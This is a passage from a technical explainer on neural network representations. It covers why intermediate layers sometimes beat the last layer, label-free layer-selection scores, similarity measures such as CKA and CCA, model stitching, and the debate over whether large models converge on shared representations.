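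In several other cases, the best representation came at or near the end of the network. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a model trained specifically to produce representations for search, did best at its final layer. For finding the video that matches a written description, the final or nearly final layers were generally best. X-CLIP's normal output, which includes further processing after the last layer, scored higher than any of its layers at classification and clustering. When Skean and colleagues probed four well-known image transformers on ImageNet, accuracy kept rising up to the last layer.

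### The best of many layers

Someone who tests every layer and reports the best one will tend to find an improvement even if there is none. Suppose a network has 24 equally useful layers, and a probe on any of them would be right 80% of the time in the long run. With 1,000 test images, chance gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 points.

If the errors are independent, the highest of 24 such measurements will be about 1.95 standard deviations too high on average, so the "best" layer will seem about 2.5 points better than the last. In practice, probes on different layers tend to misclassify the same images. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the false gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, it is still about 1.2 points, which is as large as some reported gains.

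Pinto compared the last layer with whichever intermediate layer had the best test score, which favors the intermediate layers because there are more of them. If all the layers of a 12-layer encoder were equally good, an intermediate layer would still win 11 times out of 12 by luck. Pinto's encoders have 12, 15, 5, 5 and 4 layers. Averaged over these encoders, an intermediate layer would win 84% of the time by luck, slightly more often than the 81% that Pinto found. Pinto's result is therefore no evidence that intermediate layers are better.

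The size of the gains is more convincing, particularly for one task about a liver enzyme, where they averaged 19.8%. Deeper encoders also gained more (7.9% for the one with 12 layers, 3.7% for the one with 4), but chance would produce some of that difference because they have more layers to choose from.

Selection can't plausibly explain the largest gaps, such as Gemma 4's 0.168, especially because Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues repeated those tests with ten random seeds. But selection is a serious worry for gains of one or two points.

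The remedy is to choose the layer using validation examples, then measure its accuracy once on test examples that weren't used to choose it. Another option is to fix the layer in advance. Odonnat and colleagues call their best-layer results "oracle" gains, meaning upper bounds that nobody could obtain without seeing the test scores. They also report results for a fixed choice, which for images is the last layer's activations just after the nonlinearity. The table shows average accuracy over the 18 datasets for four models of the same size.

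| Image model | End of last layer | Fixed alternative | Best place for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0% | +2.3 | +4.4 |
| DINOv2 | 78.0% | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| AIMv2 | 79.4% | +0.7 | +1.8 |

The fixed alternative gives a quarter to a half of the oracle gain. Some of the remainder is real, because the best layer differs between datasets, and some is luck. The fixed gains may also be a little too high, because Odonnat and colleagues picked this alternative after seeing which places performed best on the same datasets. They also chose 60% depth for language models because it was the average best depth of the nine models they were testing. A clean test would apply both rules to new models.

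Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, choose layers on a sample of the training set, which keeps the test data out of the decision. They also question whether one should pick a single layer at all. Their method, LOES, starts by fitting a linear map W from a layer's representations X to the labels Y, minimising

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²,

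where the second term keeps the weights small. After choosing a first layer, the method computes the error that remains, R = Y − Ŷ, with Ŷ the predictions so far. It then removes from every other layer whatever the chosen layer already accounts for, and looks for the layer whose remainder best predicts R. (The full score also favours layers whose variance is spread evenly over many directions.)

Suppose layers 9 and 10 both represent an object's colour and layer 4 represents its shape. Layers 9 and 10 might have the two best individual scores, but layer 9 adds almost nothing once layer 10 is in use, so LOES would pick layer 4 next. Batra and colleagues report that such combinations consistently beat standard methods, and by more in deeper models. Part of the improvement could come from giving the classifier more inputs than a single layer provides.

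### Why the last layers might be worse

The usual explanation is that late layers specialise in whatever the network was trained to do. The XOR network from earlier shows how this could work. Here is the best accuracy that a linear probe can reach at each stage, for three different properties of the input:

| Stage | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Hidden layer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
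| Output | 75% | 75% | 100% |

Only in the hidden layer are AND, OR and XOR all easy to read. At the input, XOR is present but no linear probe can extract it. At the output, the network has merged (0, 0) with (1, 1), because it doesn't have to distinguish them to perform its task, so AND and OR are lost. XOR, the task the network performs, is still as easy to read at the output as anywhere else. If large networks behave similarly, the last layer should do well on tasks like the original one and badly on others.

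Skean and colleagues attribute the peak in the middle layers to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next item in a sequence. The four image transformers that improved all the way to the last layer had learned from labels, by filling in hidden patches, or by matching different views of a picture. A fifth, AIM, had learned to predict the next patch, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as it does in language models.

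Other results don't fit this very well. BERT isn't autoregressive, yet Skean and colleagues found that its intermediate layers were better too. AIMv2, AIM's successor, is autoregressive, but its oracle gain in the table above is about the same as DINOv3's and less than half of ViT's.

The difference between the new data and the training data seems to matter at least as much. ImageNet is similar to the data most image models were trained on. On QuickDraw, a set of simple drawings, Odonnat and colleagues found that intermediate layers were best even in DINOv3. Across their 18 datasets, the oracle gain rose with the average error of a probe on the last layer, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dataset on which the last layer already scores 99.7% leaves room for a gain of only 0.3 percentage points.

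Odonnat and colleagues ran a more careful test that kept the network and the task the same. They trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the damage became more severe, the oracle gain grew and the best layer moved earlier in the network. Lower accuracy leaves more room for gains, but that doesn't explain why the best layer moved.

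The most direct evidence comes from Odonnat and colleagues, who trained an image model further on data very different from its original training data. The best layers moved from the middle to the end, so late layers do adapt to what they are trained on. But the extra training changed both the data and the task, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the late layers had been specialised for the original data or the original task.

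The video models only partly fit the explanation. Gemma 4, which is built to generate text, peaked early or in the middle, while two models trained to produce representations peaked at or near the end. But a large version of PE-AV, which is trained to align video with sound and text, did best on one dataset at the first of its four video layers. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues point out that neither generating text nor aligning different media directly trains the averaged video representation they tested. They also warn that their models differ in architecture and data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

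### Scoring a layer without labels

Testing every layer on every task takes a lot of computation, and sometimes there are no labels to test with. Researchers have therefore looked for properties of the representations themselves that would identify a good layer. A score based on such properties would also avoid the selection problem, because it doesn't use the test labels.

The best-known one is effective rank, which estimates how many directions a layer's representations spread over. Put the representations of many inputs in a matrix Z, with one row per input. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares pₖ that add up to 1, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

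exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ.

If two directions have shares of 0.5 each, the effective rank is 2. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 1.38, because the second direction contributes little. A layer with 1,000 units can have an effective rank far below 1,000 if most of its units rise and fall together. The formula is called RankMe when it is used to judge representations. The argument for preferring a high value is that classes are more likely to be linearly separable when representations occupy more dimensions.

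Matrix entropy is closely related. It uses the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which are the squares of the singular values:

S = −Σ qₖ log qₖ, with qₖ = σₖ² / Σⱼ σⱼ².

Squaring makes the large shares larger. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.988 and 0.012, and exp(S) is only 1.07. Effective rank is greater than exp(S) in this example, which contradicts a theorem by Skean and colleagues that it never is. Their inequality appears to be the wrong way round. In their proof, they rescale the singular values and the eigenvalues so that each list adds up to 1, but then treat one as the square of the other. Their experiments don't depend on the theorem.

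Matrix entropy can be calculated in two ways. Prompt entropy measures how much the token vectors within one text vary, and is low when they are similar. Dataset entropy measures how widely the vectors for different texts spread, where each text's vector is the average of its token vectors.

Intrinsic dimension counts the dimensions of the surface on which the representations lie, even if it is curved. Points spaced evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2, since they extend equally in two directions, but an intrinsic dimension of 1, since one number is enough to say where a point is on the circle. A common estimate, called TwoNN, needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ satisfies

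P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ.

The second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest for half of the points in one dimension, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions. TwoNN finds the dimension that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances.

Another score, curvature, depends on word order. It is the average angle by which the representation turns from one token to the next. Invariance scores measure how close the representations of two copies of a text are when the copies contain different typing errors.

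### Do these scores find the best layer?

Skean and colleagues compared such scores with task performance across the layers of a Pythia model and found strong associations for all of them. Curvature and two invariance scores had the strongest associations. In BERT, a different invariance score and dataset entropy had the strongest.

These associations are weaker evidence than they seem. A network has only a few dozen layers, and most quantities change smoothly from one layer to the next, so any two quantities are likely to be correlated. Most of the relationships in Pythia were also negative, so layers with higher entropy tended to do worse. *Does Representation Matter?* likewise reports a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of Llama 3's layers and its performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Someone who follows the usual advice to pick the layer with the highest rank could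 therefore end up with one of the worse layers.

A stricter test is to let the score choose a layer and see what the choice costs. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues measured this cost, called regret, as the best layer's performance minus that of the chosen layer. These are the averages over their 21 comparisons:

| Rule for choosing a layer | Average regret (points) |
|---|---|
| Highest RankMe | 1.43 |
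| Always the last layer | 2.49 |
| Highest effective rank of the standardised covariance | 3.99 |
| Lowest local intrinsic dimension | 4.47 |
| Highest local intrinsic dimension | 9.97 |

Choosing a layer with RankMe improved on always using the last layer by about one point, while the other rules did worse than that default. The rule in the third row also measures effective rank, but it first puts all the units on a common scale and uses squared singular values. Such details can turn an improvement into a loss, which is a reason to be cautious about RankMe's small advantage.

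Intrinsic dimension failed because its relationship with performance changes from task to task. In one model, its rank correlation with performance was +0.94 on a set of cooking videos and −0.66 on clustering clips of human actions. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues suggest that a high value can reflect either useful detail or irrelevant variation, and a low value can reflect either abstraction or a collapsed representation.

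Their retrieval experiments show that a score can correlate well with performance and still be a poor way to choose layers. For text and video layers, they measured the distance between the distributions of text and video representations. Smaller distances went with better retrieval, with median rank correlations of −0.69 and −0.77 on two datasets. Yet choosing the pair of layers with the smallest distance lost 0.30 in retrieval performance on a scale from 0 to 1, while using the model's normal output lost 0.01. The distance doesn't depend on which text belongs to which video, so it would stay the same if every text were matched to the wrong video, even though retrieval would fail completely.

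Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, trained small nonlinear probes to predict from a language model's hidden states whether its answer was false or unsupported. The best layer was always a middle one, but which one depended on the model and the dataset. They tried choosing the layer without labels, by the highest RankMe, the lowest curvature or the highest intrinsic dimension. They also tried several rules that need labels, such as the probe's loss on validation examples after a single training run. None of these methods was both reliable and efficient.

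Wang and colleagues based their own rule on how intrinsic dimension changes with depth. It often has one peak in the middle layers and a higher one near the output. Suppose the values in eight successive layers are 10, 14, 18, 15, 13, 16, 22 and 20. Choosing the highest value selects layer 7, while their rule selects layer 3, the first peak. To avoid stopping at a small bump, they skip a peak if the values climb steadily past it within the next few layers. They suggest that the first peak reflects meaning, while the second appears because the network is preparing to produce particular words.

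Wang and colleagues report that this rule consistently finds the best layer or one nearly as good. But they devised it after seeing the same two-peak pattern across their models and datasets, so it still needs testing on models that weren't used to design it. The rule also doesn't remove the need for labels, because training the probe requires them. If there is enough compute to fit a probe to every layer, it is safer to set aside some of those labels and use them to choose the layer.

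## How can the layers of two networks be compared?

The methods described so far examine one network at a time. Researchers also want to know whether two networks have learned the same thing, for example when two copies of one design start from different random weights and reach the same accuracy. They can't match units by position, because the units in a layer have no fixed order. The seventh unit in one network may behave like the two-hundredth in the other, or like a weighted sum of several of the other's units.

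### Which differences should a score ignore?

Suppose we record two layers' activations for the same n inputs. Let X be the table for the first layer, with one row per input and one column per unit, and let Y be the table for the second. We subtract each column's mean so that every unit's activations average zero.

The layer after X computes f(XW + b). Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, where A is any invertible matrix, leaves the product XW and the network's output unchanged. If A shuffles the columns of X, it only reorders the units. If A is a rotation, each new unit is a mixture of the old ones, as when Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's channels. A can also stretch some directions and shrink others.

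Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a similarity score that ignores all these changes is useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With three images and a layer of three units, for example, some invertible A turns any table in which no row is a weighted sum of the others into any other table of this kind. A score that ignores A must therefore rate all such layers as identical. This matters in practice because some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images.

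Kornblith and colleagues concluded that a similarity score should stay the same when a layer is rotated (which includes reordering its neurons) or rescaled as a whole, but should change when some directions are stretched more than others. They note that networks trained from different random weights develop similar strongest directions, so the relative strength of directions seems to carry information. Counting unequal stretching as a difference is a judgement about what matters, since the next layer can undo a stretch as easily as a rotation.

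### Comparing the similarities between inputs

One way to avoid matching units is to compare inputs instead. For each layer separately, one measures the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs. A hundred images give a 100 × 100 table of distances, however many units the layer has. If Dᵢⱼ is the distance between inputs i and j in the first layer and Eᵢⱼ is their distance in the second, a common score is

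correlation of Dᵢⱼ with Eᵢⱼ, over all pairs i < j.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between inputs in one layer with the distances between the same inputs in the other. The score is high if both layers place two cats close together and a cat far from a truck, even if no unit in one layer resembles any unit in the other. Rotating a layer doesn't change the distances, so it doesn't change the score. Neuroscientists have used RSA to compare brain areas, people and species, and to compare brains with networks.

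### Canonical correlation and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of units in each layer such that the two sums are as strongly correlated as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v.

CCA then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until one layer has no directions left. The score is the average of the ρᵢ or of their squares. Applying any invertible A leaves the score unchanged, so CCA has the problem described above. It also gives the same weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary and directions in which they vary a lot.

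Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, proposed removing the directions with little variance before applying CCA. They keep only enough principal components to explain a fixed share of each layer's variance, such as 99%. They used this method to follow networks during training and found that lower layers settled before higher ones, which agrees with what Zeiler and Fergus saw in their visualizations.

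### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its usual form, linear CKA, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The score lies between 0 and 1. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. It also equals

Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ,

which compares two tables of similarities between inputs, so linear CKA is closely related to RSA.

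A third way to write the numerator shows how CKA differs from CCA. If λₐ is the strength of principal component a in the first layer (its squared singular value), μ_b is the strength of component b in the second, and uₐ and v_b are the patterns of these components across the inputs, scaled to length 1, the numerator is

Σ λₐ μ_b (uₐ · v_b)², summed over all pairs a and b.

CCA's mean squared correlation uses the same sum without λ and μ. CKA therefore gives most weight to the strongest directions.

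For layers with one unit each, CKA is just the squared correlation between the two units. Suppose that one unit's activations for three inputs are (−1, 0, 1) and the other's are (1, −2, 1). Both lists already average zero, and their dot product is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so CKA is 0. Now add a fourth input that gives 30 in both layers. Both means become 7.5, and subtracting them gives (−8.5, −7.5, −6.5, 22.5) and (−6.5, −9.5, −6.5, 22.5). The score is now

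675² / (677 × 681) ≈ 0.99.

One input has moved the score across almost the whole scale, although the activations for the first three inputs are as unrelated as before.

### Matching layers of networks trained from different seeds

Kornblith and colleagues tested these scores on ten convolutional networks with the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initial weights. For each layer of one network, they used each score to find the most similar layer in another. If a score is good, that layer should be at the same depth.

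| Score | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| CCA (two versions) | 1.4% and 10.6% |
| SVCCA (two versions) | 9.9% and 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Guessing among about ten layers would be right roughly 10% of the time, so CCA and SVCCA had almost no success. The scores differed much less in accuracy for transformers, where all of them did better than chance and one version of CCA was among the best.

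The same paper used CKA to find a fault in a network made eight times as deep by repeating its layers. More than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Linear classifiers fitted to each layer confirmed the problem, since their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

Matching layers is a fairly easy test, because the right layer only has to score higher than the wrong ones. Passing it doesn't show what a CKA of 0.8 means, or whether two layers with a high score are equally useful.

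### How a few inputs can decide the score

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to CKA if one copies a layer's representations and moves some of them a long way in one direction. Let ρ be the share of inputs that stay in place and m their average representation. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

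[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²] × √D,

where D estimates how many directions the representations spread over. The limit is the same if the other group moves instead. When only one input out of 10,000 moves, we can therefore put that input's share into the formula, and the first factor is about 0.0001.

The one-unit layers show the same effect. If both layers respond to four inputs with (−1, 0, 1, 0), CKA is 1. Changing the last activation in one layer from 0 to 30 lowers CKA to 0.003.

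Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the last-layer representations of one class in a direction that crossed no boundaries between classes. CKA soon fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both versions. Moving a single image had a similar effect, but it had to be moved much farther.

They also retrained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its layers. They could make all the layers appear similar or all appear different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.5%. With other targets, the grid of scores formed a Christmas tree or a carrot. In the network whose layers all appeared similar, training had moved a group of images from one class far away from the rest.

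Davari and colleagues say that these transformations may never arise in many applications. But outliers do occur naturally. Their paper cites a 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that a few dominant inputs caused the large blocks of similar layers that CKA had shown in very wide and very deep networks. A simple precaution is to compute CKA again without the inputs whose representations are furthest from the average.

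Layers that differ can also get a high similarity score. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with one trained on random labels and one with random weights, and found fairly high CKA in the early layers. They argue that these layers are not really similar because their filters look drastically different. The filters' appearance alone is weak evidence, since CKA is supposed to ignore rotations and a rotation can change how every filter looks. Chowers and Weiss found that energy profiles agreed between networks trained on true labels and random labels. However, Davari and colleagues report that linear probes also support their conclusion.

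### Does the score follow what the network can do?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a similarity score should respond to changes that affect what a representation can be used for, and not to other changes. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the lowest-variance ones, and measured how well a probe could still classify the sentiment of a sentence. To decide whether a score had detected the deletion, they compared the difference it measured between the original and reduced layers with the difference it usually measured between two BERTs trained from different seeds.

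CKA passed this threshold only when 97% of the components had been removed and the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance was 50%). Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the more important directions, passed it when about 55% had been removed and accuracy was still 75%.

CKA misses such losses because it multiplies the strengths of the components. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units, and the activations of the first vary ten times as much as those of the second. Their strengths are then 100 and 1. If we delete the second unit, CKA between the old and new layers is

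100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995.

If only the second unit distinguished cats from dogs, a probe for cats would drop to chance.

PWCCA had a different weakness. It rated the seventh layers of two BERTs with different seeds as less similar than any two layers that included the seventh within one BERT. A third measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, came between the two. It rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left:

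min ‖Y − XQ‖², over all rotations Q.

Ding and colleagues then calculated rank correlations between each measure and differences in accuracy. A correlation near 1 means that the further apart two representations are by that measure, the more they differ in accuracy.

| What varies between BERT models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
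| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed for final training only | Unfamiliar sentences (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds for both stages of training | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds for both stages of training | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was never far behind the best measure, while CKA and PWCCA each had a clear weakness. In the third row, models that differed only in their final seed had very different accuracy on HANS, so some of PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed reflected real differences in behaviour rather than noise. None of the measures helped much in the last two rows.

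### Widths, copies and sample sizes

CKA also depends on the numbers of units and inputs, which have little to do with what a layer has learned. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that ordinary CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random activations if there are many more units than inputs. In a very wide layer, the random representations of different inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so any two such layers have nearly the same table of similarities between inputs. For two layers with p random units each and n inputs, the expected score is roughly p/(p + n). With 1,000 units, that is 0.91 for 100 inputs and 0.09 for 10,000. A debiased version of CKA corrects this.

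Other details can lower the score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA close to 0, and that duplicating units is enough to cause this. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units of equal strength. If we add more and more copies of one unit, CKA between the new layer and the original falls towards 1/√100 = 0.1, although the copies add no information. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise can also lower CKA between otherwise identical representations.

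*A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that different versions of CKA give different values on the same data. The choice of inputs also affects the measured similarity. According to *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), whether two models' similarity on one dataset carries over to another depends mainly on how the models were trained, and less on their architecture or size.

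### A benchmark for similarity scores

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that compares 24 of the many scores in use. It covers 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items), and its six tests use two kinds of right answer.

Two of the tests, like those of Ding and colleagues, are based on predictions. Both tests use ten models that differ only in their seeds, and check whether a score rises and falls with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. A disadvantage is that two models with the same representations can make different predictions because their final classifiers differ.

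The other four are based on how the researchers made the models. In one, groups of five models learn from labels that are partly random, and the share of random labels differs between groups, from 0% to 100%. In another, the training data contain an artificial clue to the label, and the groups differ in how reliable the clue is. In a third, the groups differ in how much their training examples were altered. In all three, models from the same group should be more similar than models from different groups. The last test checks whether layers within one network become less similar as they get further apart.

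These answers depend on assumptions that may be wrong. For example, a model could ignore an unreliable clue and learn much the same features as a model that never had one. Still, a score that can't distinguish models trained on true labels from models trained on random labels is a poor choice for judging what training has achieved. Testing for several kinds of difference also makes it harder to favour a score just because it suits one experiment.

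### Joining two networks

Model stitching is a more direct test, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. One takes the front layers of network A and the back layers of network B, freezes both, and trains a simple layer s to connect them. The stitching penalty is

min over s of error(B_back(s(A_front(x)))) − error(B).

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used a linear map for s, which for convolutional networks mixes the channels at each position. This map can reorder, rotate or stretch A's representation, but it should be too weak to learn the task itself. To check this, they stitched the front of an untrained network to a trained back. The penalty was high, especially when the stitch came late in the network. When they instead let all of B's back layers keep training, the penalty could be about the same for a trained front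 as for a random one.

When two networks differed only in their starting weights, replacing the front layers of one with those of the other raised the error by at most 3 percentage points. When one network had learned from labels and the other without them, the increase was at most 5 points, and CKA similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the architecture and task.

A low penalty shows that B's later layers can use the output of A's early layers, which a similarity score can't show. The penalty is also easier to interpret, since 3 points means 3 more mistakes per 100 images, whereas a fall in CKA from 0.9 to 0.8 doesn't correspond to any known loss. Adding 1,000 random units to a layer lowers CKA, but the stitch can give those units a weight of zero.

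Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. Bansal and colleagues found that a weaker network could improve when its early layers were replaced with those of a network trained on more data or for longer. CKA is symmetric, so it could only show that the two sets of early layers were different.

But a successful stitch doesn't prove that two representations are alike. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small stitched ResNets could reach high accuracy even when the new front ended at a much later layer than the front it replaced. They suspect that the stitch produces some other representation that leads to similar outputs.

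The XOR network from earlier shows how this can happen. Its second layer computes h₁ − 2h₂. We can stitch the final output of one copy into the hidden layer of another by setting h₁ to that output and h₂ to 0. The second copy then outputs XOR correctly, although the stitched value lacks the hidden layer's information about AND and OR. Stitching the raw input into the hidden layer doesn't work, because a linear stitch followed by a linear second layer can't compute XOR. So a low penalty means that A's front is good enough for B's task, but it may have discarded information that B's own layers keep.

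### Are large models becoming more alike?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that capable models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Part of their evidence is that as vision and language models get larger, the distances between items in a vision model's representation become more similar to those in a language model's.

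One can make such a comparison by giving photographs to one model and their captions to the other. For each item i, one finds its k nearest neighbours in each model, Nᵢ and Mᵢ, and calculates the average overlap,

(1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ| / k.

If k is 10 and the models share three neighbours for a typical item, the overlap is 0.3. With 1,000 items, the overlap expected by chance would be about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues suggest several causes, including that fewer representations suit a model that has to perform many tasks, and that deep networks tend towards simple solutions. If this is right, larger models might also become more like brains, which represent the same world. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies and concluded that they support the hypothesis. But the evidence on size is mixed. Several studies found that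 larger language models predicted brain activity better, but one study compared them with untrained models of the same size and found that the advantage shrank or even reversed after it controlled for the number of dimensions.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Width raises the scores as it does for the random layers described above. Depth raises them because researchers often report the most similar pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

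They correct for this by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with the caption for a truck, and computing the score again. Repeating this shows how high the score can get when the paired inputs are unrelated. Two random layers with a CKA of 0.91 would still score about 0.91 after shuffling, so the correction would remove their apparent similarity.

After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared for CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes, which compare whole representations. The trend remained for the overlap of nearest neighbours, although the distances to those neighbours did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on which items they place close together.

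Two later papers dispute this reading. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Suppose one model places a cat at a distance of 1 from a lion and 3 from a truck, while another has distances of 1 and 30. Both place the lion closer to the cat, but they disagree on how far away the truck is. The paper argues that models share this kind of order across the whole dataset, not only among close neighbours, while their agreement on exact distances weakens.

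In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction itself may have removed the trend in CKA because of how it treats the maximum over layers. They conclude that whether whole representations converge is still an open question. They also note that Huh and colleagues claim much more than their evidence supports, since two models can have the same nearest neighbours without having the same representation.

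*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations and not from a shared reality. Models trained on overlapping collections of text and images could easily learn the same spurious correlations. Shuffling the inputs can't rule this out, because it destroys every correspondence between the models, whether or not that correspondence reflects something true about the world. A better test would compare models trained on data with different biases, at layers chosen in advance.

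## Are single units the right thing to inspect?

Similarity scores such as CKA ignore rotations, so they treat a layer's units as no more meaningful than any other set of axes. Pictures and scores of single units instead assume that each unit stands for something on its own. The alternative is to look for meaningful directions, which are weighted sums of units, such as h₁ − 2h₂ in the XOR network.

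### An inventory of units

The most thorough case for inspecting single units is a 2020 inventory of the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1. Researchers looked at synthetic pictures and real examples for the units, and at the weights connecting them to neighbouring layers, then sorted the units into families.

Most first-layer units were Gabor filters or detectors of contrast between colours. The Gabor filters nearly always came in pairs with opposite signs. If one filter gives a for some edge, its partner gives −a, and a second-layer unit that adds the two after a ReLU receives

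max(0, a) + max(0, −a) = |a|.

The second layer had a family of units that responded to an edge whichever side was dark. In the third layer, about a quarter of the units detected lines, and others detected small curves and corners. The fourth layer had detectors for circles, triangles and the absence of colour. The fifth had detectors for fur and for boundaries between objects, and crude detectors for heads.

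The weights make this evidence stronger than pictures alone. If a unit's picture shows a circle and its largest weights come from curve detectors arranged in a ring, the circle is unlikely to be an artefact of the visualisation method.

The units became harder to categorize in deeper layers. Two families covered most of the first layer, but many fifth-layer units fitted no neat category. Some seemed to be early stages of a detector for an animal's body part, but they still responded to much else. The researchers describe their families as ad hoc and admit that they spent only a few minutes on some units.

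Later layers have meaningful units too, as Network Dissection found in scene classifiers. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports the same for a network trained to generate images, although its training data didn't label the concepts the units matched.

### Random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already questioned whether single units are special. The usual way to examine unit i is to find the images x that maximise φ(x) · eᵢ, where φ(x) is the layer's representation of x and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and looked for the images that maximise φ(x) · v.

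In a convolutional network for handwritten digits, the images that scored highest on one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those that scored highest on one random direction in activation space shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

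But they judged the images by eye, and a direction that mixes two concepts can seem to respond to only one if you look only at its top images. Suppose a layer has a dog unit d that reaches 10 and a car unit c that reaches 6. The direction (d + c)/√2 reaches 7.1 for dogs and 4.2 for cars, so its top images could all be dogs even though it also responds to cars. Network Dissection's rotation experiment scored units over a whole dataset and found that they matched concepts better than random mixtures of units did.

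Whether units are special also depends on the layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that a layer has a privileged basis when something in the design, such as a ReLU applied to each unit separately, makes the units' own axes different from other directions. A transformer's residual stream has no such feature, so the invertible changes described in the discussion of similarity scores could give it completely different "units" without affecting the output. (Normalisation steps complicate this slightly.)

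This may help explain why random directions did as well as neurons in the BERT study but worse in Network Dissection, where the convolutional channels pass through ReLUs. Scoring a single entry of a residual stream is hard to justify unless random directions do worse on the same test.

### More features than units

Even with a privileged basis, many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues noticed this in synthetic pictures of units, many of which were "strange mixtures of ideas" (quoted in *"I know it when I see it"*, 2017). According to Elhage and colleagues, clean units seem to be rare in large language models.

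One explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has units as overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

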